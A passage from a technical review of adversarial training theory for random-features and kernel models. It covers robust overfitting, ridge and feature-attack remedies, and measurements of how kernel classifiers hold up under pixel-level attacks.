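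Ordinary training doesn't have this problem, because the minimum-norm interpolator keeps only ‖a‖² small. Learning a slope of 1 requires ‖a‖² ≈ 4d/m, which falls with width at the same rate as the ‖a‖² required for memorizing. The implicit ridge penalty on the linear component is therefore about 0.36d at any width. For adversarial training under a weak attack, the same calculation gives a penalty of about 0.36m when m is much larger than n and d. Widening an adversarially trained network thus has the same effect on its linear component as increasing a ridge penalty without limit.

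### Numbers for plentiful data

Hassani and Javanmard's equations simplify when n and m are both much larger than d. Solving them in that limit with τ² = 0.5 gives the adversarial risks below. The last column is the share of training labels that the model trained at r = 0.1 fits exactly.

| m/n | Adversarial training, r = 0.1 | Ordinary training, r = 0.1 | Adversarial training, r = 1 | Labels fitted exactly, r = 0.1 |
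| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| near 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.50 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 1.27 | 1.57 | 7% |
| 1 | 2.46 | infinite | 1.72 | 39% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.27 | 2.16 | nearly 100% |
| 4 | 1.20 | 0.84 | 2.86 | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 1.32 | 0.69 | 2.66 | nearly 100% |
| infinite | 1.50 | 0.62 | 1.50 | 100% |

At r = 0.1, adversarial training helps narrow models but harms wide ones. With half as many neurons as samples, it lowers the risk from 1.27 to 1.01. With ten times as many neurons as samples, it nearly doubles the risk under the attack used in training, from 0.69 to 1.32. The linear component of the wide model has a slope of only 0.23.

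The best model in the r = 0.1 columns is either narrow, with m well above d but far below n, or very wide with ordinary training. Both have risk close to 0.62, the lowest of any linear function. A linear target only requires m to be large compared with d, so when n/d is large, a narrow model is sufficient and the optimum moves below m/n = 1. When n/d is 3, a model with fewer neurons than samples has fewer than 3d neurons and approximates the target poorly, so some overparameterization helps.

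Under a weak attack, noise causes the peak in risk. Near m = n, fitting every label would take a very large gradient, so under attack the model fits only some of them. The risk is highest where the model has just enough neurons to fit most of the noise, but not enough to do so with a small gradient. In this limit the peak is at about m = 1.2n for r = 0.1, with a risk of 3.1. Under a stronger attack, the model leaves more labels unfitted and needs more neurons before it memorizes them. For r = 1 the peak is near m = 5n, with a risk of about 2.9. Without noise, there is no peak at r = 0.1, and the risk rises from 0.01 for models with fewer neurons than samples to 0.20 at m = 2n and 0.72 at m = 10n, which matches the curves that rise over the whole range. At r = 1 there is a peak even without noise, because the attack keeps the slope of the linear component well below 1, and the nonlinear part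 memorizes the rest of the target as if it were noise.

### How far the claim reaches

The results for r = 1 are weaker evidence than they look. At that radius, even the true function does worse than predicting zero and the best linear function does only slightly better, so almost any error in the fit pushes the risk above 1.5. Much of this comes from the fixed-label convention. The results for r = 0.1 are more informative, because a risk of 0.62 is attainable there but a wide adversarially trained model has a risk of 1.5. That failure doesn't depend on the convention, since predicting zero is much worse than the true function under consistent attacks too.

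The missing ridge penalty matters more. Memorizing adds little to a wide network's training objective only because nothing but the gradient limits the output weights. With a penalty of λm‖a‖², memorizing would add about the same amount at every width, since the factor m cancels the fall in ‖a‖². When n is much larger than d, a suitable λ would prevent memorization and barely affect the slope, and an infinitely wide model could then come close to the lowest risk of any linear function. The curves therefore describe the combined effect of width and unpenalized adversarial training, and don't show that a wide model has to be fragile.

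The linear target also favours narrow models, since the nonlinear part of the network has nothing to learn and can only memorize. A nonlinear target would probably not change this in the proportional limit, where its nonlinear part acts like label noise. Extra neurons would help with a quadratic target and about d² samples and features, but Hassani and Javanmard's proof does not extend directly to that case. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) shows that replacing random features with Gaussian ones can give wrong answers at this quadratic scale, even without an attack, and derives a corrected Gaussian model. It also notes that the replacement affects the training error less than the test error, because a small change in the data can move the minimizer far while barely changing the minimum loss. The step from training loss to test error in the proof would therefore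 need extra care.

The theorem also assumes a frozen first layer. Training that layer can turn neurons towards the target, which makes learning easier relative to memorizing, but it can also place neurons so as to memorize more efficiently. The theorem doesn't establish which effect is larger. Hassani and Javanmard cite experiments by Boxi Wu and colleagues in which wider deep networks were more accurate on clean inputs but often less stable under perturbations. Those experiments are consistent with the direction of the theorem's result, but they don't show that the mechanism is the same.

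Peng and Yang raise two other objections. The first is that the result depends on Gaussian inputs and noise, and the proof does depend on them. The second is that the adversarially trained model does not interpolate, so the result has little bearing on interpolating networks. This is right for narrow models and strong attacks. At r = 1 and m = n, for example, the model fits only about 3% of its labels exactly. But at r = 0.1 and m = 2n it fits all but about one in a million, so a wide model under a weak attack practically interpolates.

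### Related results from 2025 and 2026

In recent exact results for classifiers with a tuned penalty, Vilucchio and colleagues plot a total error that falls as width grows. This fits the view that the missing penalty largely causes the harm in the regression curves, although the two results are not directly comparable because the task and the error measure differ.

*Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* analyzes how adversarial training evolves over time for models that depend on the input through a single linear function. The inputs may have unequal variances or come from two Gaussian classes. Training uses stochastic gradient descent with a fresh sample at every step, and when d is large the risk follows a system of differential equations. For squared loss with a single class, adversarial training behaves, up to constants, like ordinary least squares with a learning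 rate and a ridge penalty that change during training. Both depend on the ratio of the weight vector's length to the root mean squared error, which is the ratio G/M of the static theory. If this ratio converges, the weights converge to the solution of a ridge regression. No constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the minimizer, even without label noise, whereas in ordinary noiseless least squares a constant rate can. Because each sample is used only once, there is no fixed training set to overfit, so the harm from width that Hassani and Javanmard found cannot arise in the same way.

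The self-adjusting penalty is also visible in Hassani and Javanmard's training loss. At the minimum, adversarial training acts on the gradient like a penalty ½ρG² with

ρ = r(mean|e| + rG)/G.

For a weak attack and a model that doesn't memorize, the strength of the penalty is roughly r times the typical size of the label noise, divided by the steepness of the fit. Noisier labels therefore strengthen the penalty without any tuning.

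*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) turns this into a guarantee for kernel methods in which the attacker perturbs the features instead of the inputs. In its bound for kernel ridge regression, the best λ is proportional to the noise level divided by the norm of the target, and a user rarely knows either. Adversarial kernel training comes close to the same error with an attack radius that depends on neither. It penalizes the norm of the whole function, which increases when the model fits noise, however wide the model is. Hassani and Javanmard's setting instead penalizes the average gradient. Once a wide model memorizes its labels, including their noise, mean|e| is zero and ρ drops to r², so the penalty no longer responds to the noise.

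*Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) studies Sobolev training, which involves no attacker and fits the target's derivatives as well as its values. It considers derivatives along k directions and reduces the test errors for both values and derivatives to equations for two symmetric matrices of size k + 1. Adversarial training penalizes all slope, including the slope that the target needs, while Sobolev training penalizes only the difference from the target's slope. Sobolev training therefore would not push a wide network to flatten its linear component in the same way, but it requires derivative data, which ordinary regression problems don't include.

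## Robust overfitting and its remedies

In adversarial training of deep networks, the error on attacked test inputs often rises late in the run while the adversarial training loss keeps falling. Rice, Wong and Kolter reported this effect, known as robust overfitting, in 2020. It occurs in solvable models even without any noise, although label noise is a plausible cause because an attack magnifies whatever a model has fitted to noise. The theories give conflicting descriptions of a fully trained model.

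### Linear regression without noise

In 2021, Donhauser, Țifrea and colleagues gave the first proof of robust overfitting on noiseless data in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*. Their inputs are standard Gaussian and the labels are exactly ⟨β, x⟩ with ‖β‖ = 1. They fit ridge regression to clean inputs and calculate its risk under consistent attacks, which cannot change the true label, as n and d grow in proportion.

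Let c be the component of the fitted vector along β. For n below d, it rises from 0 under an infinite penalty to n/d for the minimum-norm interpolator. Written in terms of c, the limiting formulas become

R = (1 − c)² / (1 − c²d/n),

P = R − (1 − c)²,

risk under attack = R + 2√(2/π)·r√(RP) + r²P.

Here R is the ordinary error and P is the squared length of the fitted vector's component orthogonal to β. Consistent attacks can exploit only this component.

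Without noise, R is lowest at c = n/d, so no positive penalty improves the ordinary error. A small reduction in c from this value raises R in proportion to the square of the reduction, but lowers P in direct proportion to it. Therefore, for every r above zero, a small enough ridge penalty lowers the risk under attack.

For r = 0.4, the radius Donhauser and colleagues plot, the formulas give these values:

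| n/d | Ordinary error of the interpolator | Its risk under attack | Lowest risk under attack with ridge | Best λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 1/4 | 0.75 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 3.6 |
| 1/6 | 0.83 | 1.07 | 0.99 | 15 |

With four or more dimensions per sample, the interpolator's risk exceeds 1, the risk of always predicting zero. The ridge penalty brings the risk below 1, but the reduction is only 3% to 8%, and with six dimensions per sample (n/d = 1/6) the best ridge fit is barely better than predicting zero.

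Here the model overfits under attack, but it trains on clean inputs, so this is not yet a failure of adversarial training. Donhauser and colleagues chose clean training because adversarial training with ordinary Euclidean attacks keeps linear regression from interpolating, much as a ridge penalty does. Training against consistent attacks would recover β exactly, but constructing them requires knowing β.

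### Classifiers that fit every attacked label

A classifier only has to get the sign right, so in high dimension it can fit every training label even under attack. Donhauser and colleagues study this case with logistic regression. The label is the sign of the first coordinate, and the attacker can change each coordinate by up to r. In one experiment with n = 1000 samples, d = 8000 dimensions and r = 0.1, the model reaches 100% accuracy on the attacked training set once the ridge penalty is weak enough. Weakening the penalty further substantially increases both the ordinary and the adversarial test error, as does running gradient descent for longer without a penalty.

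The attack itself could introduce noise, because moving the first coordinate by 0.1 changes the true label of about 8% of the inputs. To rule this out, Donhauser and colleagues also trained against consistent attacks, which don't change the true label. The overfitting remained, and the test errors were similar.

They explain this by the attacker's gain, which is r times the sum of the absolute weights. For a weight vector of length 1, the gain is 0.1 if all the weight is on one coordinate and about 8.9 if it is spread evenly over 8000, so robustness requires sparse weights. A strong penalty keeps the weights small, where the logistic loss is almost linear, so training maximizes the average margin (the average distance by which samples clear the decision boundary). A sparse vector has a large average margin. With a weak penalty, training instead maximizes the smallest margin in the training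 set. The true function has an average margin of 0.80 on this problem, but its smallest margin among 1000 samples is only about 0.001. Increasing the smallest margin requires putting weight on many irrelevant coordinates, all of which the attacker can exploit.

Donhauser and colleagues present this explanation as a conjecture supported by simulations. They also derive exact limiting errors, which confirm that the penalty helps but are too complicated to show why. In one experiment that fits the explanation well, flipping some of the training labels lowered the unpenalized classifier's adversarial test error, because the model could no longer fit every label and stopped maximizing the smallest margin. A tuned ridge penalty still did better at every noise level.

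### Kernel regression with flat spots

In kernel regression, an attack on the inputs constrains the gradient at the training points, and this can make the function steeper elsewhere. Zhang and Li (2023), in *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, minimize

(1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ r of (yᵢ − f(xᵢ + δᵢ))² + λ‖f‖²

for a fixed training set, and let r and λ go to zero together. As long as λ is well above r^2.5 and well below r, the solution approaches the function that minimizes

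(1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖² + (λ/r²)‖f‖²

among all functions that fit every training label. (The paper's own formula is an explicit solution of this problem. It is printed with a plus sign where the proof has a minus.)

The outcome depends on how λ compares with r²:

- If λ is much larger than r², the norm decides, and adversarial training gives nearly the ordinary minimum-norm interpolator.
- If λ is much smaller than r², the gradient term decides, and a rich enough kernel gives a function that is flat at every training input.
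- If λ is of order r², the solution is a compromise between the two.

Data augmentation, which adds random noise to the inputs and averages the loss over that noise, has a limit of the same form. Noise of length r in a random direction penalizes the squared gradient with strength r²/d instead of r², so the best ridge penalty is smaller by a factor of d.

Flat spots are harmful because the function still has to get from one label to the next. Take two inputs at −1 and 1 on a line, close together compared with the scale of the kernel, with labels −1 and 1. The ordinary interpolator is nearly the straight line f(x) = x. The function that is flat at both inputs is close to

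1.5x − 0.5x³,

whose slope midway between them is 1.5. Training against attacks at the two inputs has made the function 50% steeper between them. Zhang and Li prove that, with a linear target, some λ of order r² gives both a smaller maximum slope and a smaller test error than the ordinary interpolator, while a much smaller λ makes both worse. For general smooth kernels with enough noiseless data, they prove that too small a penalty raises the maximum slope. They have only experimental evidence that a well-chosen one lowers it.

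In a simulation with 50 training points in three dimensions and no ridge penalty, the test error of adversarial training fell for about 1000 iterations. By iteration 30,000, the test error had risen by 11% and the largest gradient on the test set by 24%. Early stopping therefore regularized the model in place of a ridge penalty.

Experiments with data augmentation on 100 MNIST images agree less well with the theory. For the digits 2 and 7, the ordinary kernel fit has a test error of 0.215, and the augmented fit has 0.160 at its best penalty. At a penalty 100 times smaller, where the theory predicts a worse result than the ordinary fit, the error is still only 0.162. Zhang and Li suspect numerical problems, but two other explanations seem at least as likely. First, the experiments add only 40 random perturbations per image, which can flatten the function in at most 40 of 784 directions. Second,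 the labels are 1 and −1, and a good classifier should be nearly constant around most images, so flat spots do less damage than with a linear target.

### Convergence near the starting weights

It was initially unclear whether adversarial training of wide networks would reach a low training loss. The usual convergence proofs fail because the attack changes whenever the weights change, and it can jump from one perturbation to a very different one. In *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) proved that training does reach a low loss for networks that stay close to their starting weights. There, the output is almost linear in the weights, whichever perturbed inputs the attack produces. The proof can therefore treat each training step as presenting a new, adversarially chosen loss function, a setting covered by the theory of online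 learning.

The theorem compares the network trained by gradient descent with the best network within a distance R of the initialization. For any ε > 0, the trained network's loss under the attack used in training comes, at some step, within ε of the best network's loss under the strongest attack. For two-layer networks with a smooth activation, the width must be of order R⁴/ε². For deep ReLU networks, the required width grows as R⁹/ε⁷, and the proof relies on an added step in gradient descent that moves the weights back whenever they leave the permitted region.

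To show that the best loss nearby is low, Gao and colleagues assume that the kernel's function space contains a function that fits all the attacked training inputs. The required R can be exponential in the dimension d. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) reduced the required width and running time to polynomial for ReLU networks. Its key step is a proof that such networks can approximate a step function while staying near their starting weights.

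Gao and colleagues also show that fitting labels under attack takes more capacity than fitting them without one. They measure capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. To fit any labels on n well-separated points under attacks of a fixed radius, a class needs a VC dimension of order nd. Without an attack, some neural networks can fit any labels with a VC dimension of order n log n. The extra factor of d also appears in the law of robustness.

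None of these theorems bounds the error on new inputs, so they do not rule out robust overfitting. They also guarantee a low loss only at the best step of training, which may not be the last.

### A separate clock for every sample

Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, follow the whole course of adversarial training in the lazy regime, for networks of any depth. They replace the attacker's fixed radius with a search that moves each input uphill on the loss for a fixed time S, at a rate ηᵢ that sets the strength of the attack. For squared loss on a linearized network, the search multiplies the error at training input i by

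wᵢ = exp(κᵢηᵢS),

where κᵢ is the squared length of the untrained network's gradient at xᵢ.

Averaged over the random start, the prediction after training time t is

fₜ(x) = K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ (I − exp(−K(X,X)Ξ(t)/n)) y,

where Ξ(t) is a diagonal matrix whose entry i is the integral of wᵢ from 0 to t. In ordinary training every entry is simply t. Adversarial training therefore gives each sample its own clock, which runs faster for inputs where the untrained network is steep or the attack is strong. (The closed form is exact only if the ratios between the clocks' speeds stay fixed. Otherwise the matrices at different times do not commute.)

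However fast it proceeds, training stops only when the error at every clean training input is zero. It only ever adds multiples of the kernel functions K(xᵢ, ·), and the minimum-norm interpolator is the only combination of these that fits all the labels. After enough training, the adversarially trained network therefore becomes the same function as an ordinarily trained one and loses any robustness it had gained. Fu and Wang call this degeneration and consider it the main cause of robust overfitting in deep networks. It would explain why early stopping helps.

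Hou and colleagues contrast this result with that of Gao and colleagues, but the two theories also model different attackers. Fu and Wang's search makes the perturbation's size proportional to the current error, so the attack on a sample disappears once the network fits its clean label. An attacker with a fixed radius r still moves the input by r and changes the output by about r‖∇f(xᵢ)‖, and training keeps reducing this gradient. Fu and Wang's linearized network also updates its weights using the features of the clean inputs instead of the attacked ones, so it cannot develop the flat spots that Zhang and Li found.

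Fu and Wang's account predicts that adversarial training ends at the ordinary interpolator, while Zhang and Li's predicts that, with too small a ridge penalty, it ends at an interpolator that can be steeper. Zhang and Li's account applies better to kernel regression with a fixed attack radius, because it keeps the attack in place until the end of training. Fu and Wang prove that very wide networks follow their linearized dynamics, but only over a fixed training time, for their own type of attack, and in a limit where the input dimension also goes to infinity.

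Their remedy, Adv-NTK, treats the n clock readings as parameters to be learned. It builds the infinitely wide network from one part of the data and adjusts the readings to minimize the adversarial loss on the rest. Fu and Wang tested it on 12,000 images from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, using 10,000 to build the network and 2000 to adjust the clocks. These are the accuracies when an attacker may change every pixel value by up to 8/255:

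| Architecture | Adversarial training at finite width | NTK, trained to the end | Adv-NTK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 26.9% | 2.8% | 23.5% |
| Fully connected, 5 layers | 21.1% | 4.7% | 21.9% |
| Fully connected, 10 layers | 10.0% | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | 12.6% | 1.3% | 26.8% |
| Convolutional, 10 layers | 10.0% | 3.5% | 13.1% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy, so adversarial training of the ten-layer finite networks evidently failed altogether, and outperforming them means little. Adv-NTK is much more robust than the fully trained NTK in nearly every experiment. But the table does not include an NTK stopped at a single well-chosen time, so some or all of the gain may come from stopping early rather than from using separate stopping times. Adv-NTK also did not beat the best finite network found during adversarial training, before robust overfitting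 set in. Fu and Wang suggest that the nonlinearity of finite networks adds robustness that their theory leaves out.

These explanations all depend on training repeatedly on the same samples, so they don't apply to the 2026 analysis of stochastic gradient descent, which uses each sample only once.

### Perturbing features instead of inputs

A different remedy changes the attack so that it penalizes the norm of the whole function. A kernel represents each input x by a feature vector φ(x), often with infinitely many entries, and every function in its space is linear in these features, f(x) = ⟨f, φ(x)⟩. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* lets the attacker move φ(x) by up to a distance ρ in any direction. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as for linear functions, the training problem is then to minimize

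(1/n) Σᵢ (|yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| + ρ‖f‖)².

Training against input attacks is also convex in f, but finding the worst perturbation of each input is generally intractable, whereas here the worst perturbation is known exactly.

To solve the problem, the paper uses the fact that, for positive a and b, (a + b)² is the smallest value of a²/s + b²/(1 − s) over s between 0 and 1. Applying this to every sample turns the loss into weighted ridge regression. The algorithm alternates between fitting a ridge regression and updating its weights and penalty. With eᵢ for the current error on sample i, the updates are

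wᵢ = 1 + ρ‖f‖/|eᵢ|,  λ = ρ² + ρ·mean|e|/‖f‖.

Samples with small errors get large weights, so the method may fit some labels exactly. It usually converges in a few rounds, each of which takes about as much computation as one kernel ridge regression. A small constant keeps the weights finite when an error is close to zero.

The penalty λ never falls below ρ², even if the model fits every label, which protects the method from the kind of overfitting Zhang and Li describe. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2h²)), moving the input by a small distance r moves its features by about r/h. A feature attack strong enough to cover input attacks of radius r therefore has ρ ≈ r/h, so the ridge penalty is at least r²/h². This minimum is of the same order in r as the best penalty in Zhang and Li's analysis, and the user does not have to tune it separately.

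The protection against input attacks comes from an inequality that holds at every input, fresh ones included:

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖.

How far it reaches depends on the kernel. For ρ = 0.1, the Gaussian kernel covers input attacks up to about 0.1h, but the kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖/h), whose functions can have sharp kinks, covers only about 0.005h. (The paper's table gives larger radii because it has ρ where the definition of distance leads to ρ². For the Gaussian kernel with ρ = 0.01, the printed radius is ten times too large.)

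The inequality limits how much an attack can change a prediction, but not the prediction's original error. It can also be very loose, because the worst direction in feature space usually can't be produced by any change to the input. The default ρ for clean data shrinks like 1/√n, so the covered radius shrinks as the training set grows. Protection at a fixed radius requires a fixed ρ, which reduces ordinary accuracy somewhat.

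The paper's experiments on the Abalone dataset, where the task is to predict the age of sea snails from body measurements, show this exchange. The scores below are R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the mean:

| Training method | No attack | Euclidean attack of length 0.1 | Every feature changed by up to 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel ridge regression, λ from cross-validation | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
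| Feature attack, ρ proportional to 1/√n | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature attack, ρ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature attack, ρ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Euclidean input attack | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |

Training with feature attacks at the default radius greatly improves robustness without worsening performance on clean data. On several other benchmarks, it also matches or beats cross-validated ridge regression without an attack.

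Training on input attacks helps surprisingly little against input attacks. The paper suggests that training on feature attacks is easier to optimize. The input version was trained for 300 epochs with a gradient method, and the paper gives its training radius as 0.05 in one place and 0.1 in another. It scores almost the same as plain ridge regression, which suggests that it was undertrained or that the training attacks were too weak. The comparison therefore favours feature attacks as a practical method, but it doesn't show that the input version would be less robust if it were optimized well.

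### Which norm and which directions to penalize

A ridge penalty limits the Euclidean norm of the weights, which is the right quantity for Euclidean attacks but not for others. In a linear classifier with weights w, a perturbation δ changes the score by ⟨w, δ⟩. If the attacker's budget limits some norm of δ, the largest possible change is the budget times the dual norm of w. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, but for an attacker who can change every coordinate by up to a fixed amount, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

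In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) calculate the exact errors of adversarially trained linear classifiers in the proportional limit, for many combinations of attack norm and penalty norm. They find that penalizing the dual norm of the attack can significantly improve both accuracy and robustness. When data are scarce, the choice of penalty matters more as the attack gets stronger. These results agree with the experiments of Donhauser and colleagues, where the attacker could change every coordinate and the ridge penalty seemed to work by making the weights sparser. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights would encourage sparsity directly.

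The trainer can also choose which directions to defend. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) keeps the ridge penalty but divides the inputs into blocks of features, which can differ in variance, in how much they help to predict the label and in how easily the attacker can change them. In the proportional limit, the errors again follow from a small set of equations. Some directions, but not all, can be defended without reducing accuracy. If the trainer doesn't know which ones, defending all directions equally is an effective default.

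This result requires features that differ from one another. With a single block, where all features are alike, and plentiful data, every kind of adversarial training performs equally well. A linear classifier's decisions depend only on the direction of its weight vector, and in this case the attack penalty changes the vector's length without favoring any direction.

### Training on derivatives

Sobolev training, which also fits the target's derivatives, would avoid the flat spots. In the example with two inputs at −1 and 1, adversarial training without enough ridge penalty pushes the slope at both inputs to zero. Sobolev training would set both slopes to the correct value of 1 and so recover the straight line.

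*Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) finds that adding gradient data when training a random features model does not always lower the test error, and that whether it helps depends on how overparameterized the model is. The paper doesn't calculate adversarial risk, so it doesn't show how much robustness the gradient data would add.

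## How kernel and random features classifiers fare on real data

Kernel methods look less fragile in measurements on simple images than in most of the theorems, which concern regression with noisy labels and inputs that have no preferred direction. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, November 2026) compares kernel classifiers with neural networks on eight datasets and concludes that kernel classifiers lose accuracy more slowly as the attack gets stronger. The data support this for small greyscale images under fairly strong attacks. On colour images and tabular data the advantage is small or absent, and some of the highest scores may partly reflect failed attacks rather than robustness.

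### Models, tuning and attacks

The main experiments use three datasets of 28 × 28 greyscale images in ten classes: FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (Japanese characters) and QMNIST (digits). Smaller experiments use the colour images of SVHN and CIFAR-10 and three tabular datasets.

A kernel classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest. Yadav and colleagues trained kernel classifiers using kernel ridge regression, kernel logistic regression and support vector machines (SVMs), which don't penalize an example that clears the decision boundary by a set margin. They used the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²)) and the Laplacian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖/σ), where σ is the length scale. Their neural networks were fully connected models, the small convolutional network LeNet-5 and the much larger WideResNet-28-10.

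The settings kept for each kind of model were those with the highest accuracy on unperturbed validation images, regardless of robustness. The search covered 40 combinations of length scale and penalty for kernel ridge regression, and 108 combinations of width, depth, learning rate and weight decay for fully connected networks.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation, so an image it gets wrong before the attack counts as a failure. In the results below, the attacker may change each pixel by up to ε, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because nobody can try every perturbation, Yadav and colleagues ran two attacks that repeatedly follow the gradient of the loss and reported the lower of the two accuracies. True robust accuracy can be lower if the attacks missed a perturbation that works.

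### Accuracy under attack

These are percentages of test images classified correctly under a 100-step gradient attack, for models trained without attacks:

| Model | FashionMNIST, no attack | ε = 8/255 | ε = 20/255 | KMNIST, no attack | ε = 8/255 | ε = 20/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel ridge regression, Laplacian | 90 | 66 | 30 | 93 | 87 | 70 |
| Kernel logistic regression, Laplacian | 88 | 73 | 48 | 92 | 85 | 63 |
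| SVM, Laplacian | 90 | 69 | 35 | 91 | 83 | 60 |
| SVM, Gaussian | 90 | 51 | 8 | 93 | 83 | 50 |
| LeNet-5 | 91 | 27 | 0 | 95 | 87 | 58 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 94 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 95 | 31 |

On FashionMNIST the kernel classifiers have a large advantage at both radii. On KMNIST and QMNIST the ranking depends on the size of the attack. On KMNIST, WideResNet is the best model in the table at 8/255, by 8 points, and the worst at 20/255. On QMNIST, Laplacian ridge regression, LeNet and WideResNet all stay above 96% accuracy at 8/255, but fall to 90%, 80% and 76% at 20/255.

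The advantage shrinks on harder images. Kernel classifiers beat the fully connected network on four of five two-class problems from CIFAR-10, by at most 4 points. LeNet did about as well as the kernels under Euclidean attacks and better when the attacker could change every pixel.

On SVHN, Yadav and colleagues also tested recursive feature machines, which alternate between fitting a kernel model and stretching the input directions along which the fitted model changes quickly. This lets a kernel method learn features. Learning features raised a Gaussian kernel's accuracy from 63% to 82% without an attack, but lowered it under all but small attacks, for example from 34% to 21% at 8/255.

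The tabular results are mixed. Under the weakest attack, kernel ridge regression kept 31% accuracy on phishing website data, compared with 42% for a fully connected network, and 51% on census data, compared with the network's 64%. On bank marketing data it did slightly better than the network, with 86% compared with 84%.

### Comparison with adversarially trained networks

The most striking number in the study comes from KMNIST at ε = 40/255. Gaussian kernel logistic regression, trained without attacks, kept 73% accuracy, while an adversarially trained LeNet kept 28% and an adversarially trained fully connected network 20%. The networks had trained against attacks of 16/255, so the test used two and a half times the radius they had prepared for. Gaussian kernel ridge regression kept only 12.5% in the same test. (For the Gaussian SVM the text gives 16.2% and the appendix 3.9%.)

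Yadav and colleagues also compared the models on 388 random FashionMNIST test images that every model classified correctly. For each image, they repeatedly adjusted the attack radius to estimate the smallest change that makes each model fail. For the median image, kernel logistic regression withstood a larger change than either adversarially trained network, although both networks had been trained against attacks of radius 8/255. On 423 KMNIST images, the median change was nearly twice as large.

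This comparison removes differences in accuracy on unperturbed images, which matters because the logistic models are among the least accurate there (Gaussian kernel logistic regression gets 87% on FashionMNIST). But the distances are estimated with the same kind of attack as the accuracies under attack, so the attack's errors affect them too.

### When the gradient misleads the attacker

A gradient-based attack can miss a harmful perturbation when the gradient is close to zero or points in the wrong direction. This is called gradient masking, and it makes a model look more robust than it is.

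In *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, Han and Rubinstein (2017) attacked SVMs trained on MNIST digits by using gradient descent to lower the top class's score. The attack succeeded against only about 24% of test images for Gaussian SVMs with σ = 1, compared with 100% for linear SVMs. With a narrow kernel, the scores are almost flat in the gap between classes. Moving an image away from its own class lowers that class's score, but it can also lower the runner-up's score, leaving the prediction unchanged. When Han and Rubinstein changed the attack to lower the ratio of the top score to the runner-up's, it succeeded against every image with about the same total change to the pixels.

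To detect gradient masking, Yadav and colleagues added an attack that doesn't use the gradient. It adds a small step in a random direction to the image, subtracts the same step from the original, and compares the loss at the two points. It averages the results over 16 or 32 directions to estimate which way the loss rises. Such an attack is normally weaker than one that uses the exact gradient, so if it does better, the gradient must be misleading.

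It did much better against random features classifiers that approximate the Laplacian kernel. These are the accuracies on KMNIST with 50,000 features:

| ε | Gradient attack | Gradient-free attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 89% | 89% |
| 1/255 | 87% | 77% |
| 8/255 | 85% | 30% |
| 20/255 | 81% | 9% |

Each feature in these models is a wave in a random direction. For the Laplacian kernel, the frequencies come from a heavy-tailed distribution, so a few waves oscillate extremely fast. These waves dominate the gradient at a point but largely cancel over the distance of an attack. Comparing the loss at two separate points reduces their effect and makes the slower trend visible.

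The gradient-free attack was weaker against all the other models. Yadav and colleagues conclude that there was no masking, but this is too strong because the check can detect only severe masking. An estimate from 16 random directions in 784 dimensions has a correlation of only about 0.14 with the true gradient. Against the Gaussian SVM on KMNIST at 20/255, the gradient-free attack left 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for the gradient attack.

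Both attacks also maximize cross-entropy loss. When the ten scores are close together, this loss gives each rival class only about a ninth of the weight of the correct class, so the attack mainly pushes the image away from its own class. Han and Rubinstein identified this weakness, which affects attacks with or without gradients. The length scales searched for logistic regression, 0.5 to 4, include the range in which Han and Rubinstein's simple attack failed. Yadav and colleagues cite their paper for the protective effect of a narrow kernel, but not for the attack that removed this effect. The 73% on KMNIST may be real, but an attack on the ratio of scores would test it better.

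### Other measurements

Several other studies found kernel classifiers fragile. In *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings* (2021), Tony Wang concluded that kernel classifiers and neural networks fail in similar ways. *An Efficient Method for Sample Adversarial Perturbations against Nonlinear Support Vector Machines* (2022) reports that barely visible changes flipped every prediction of a Gaussian SVM that separated dogs from trucks in CIFAR-10. That SVM used a very wide kernel, with a σ of about 22, so it behaved more like a linear or quadratic classifier than the narrow kernels in the 2026 study did.

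In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) used only the NTK and the training data to compute perturbations that fooled wide, lazily trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. An attacker can therefore find perturbations that fool such a network before it is trained. Fu and Wang's fully trained NTK classifiers were also fragile on CIFAR-10.

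Other results are closer to those of Yadav and colleagues. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), more flexible SVMs were more accurate and more robust on MNIST, and the narrower of two Gaussian kernels did better on both measures. For regression, the size of the attack matters greatly. In *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, kernel ridge regression did worse than predicting the mean on the Abalone data when the attacker could change each feature by up to 0.1, but it had an R² of 0.52 when the limit was 0.01.

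### More random features

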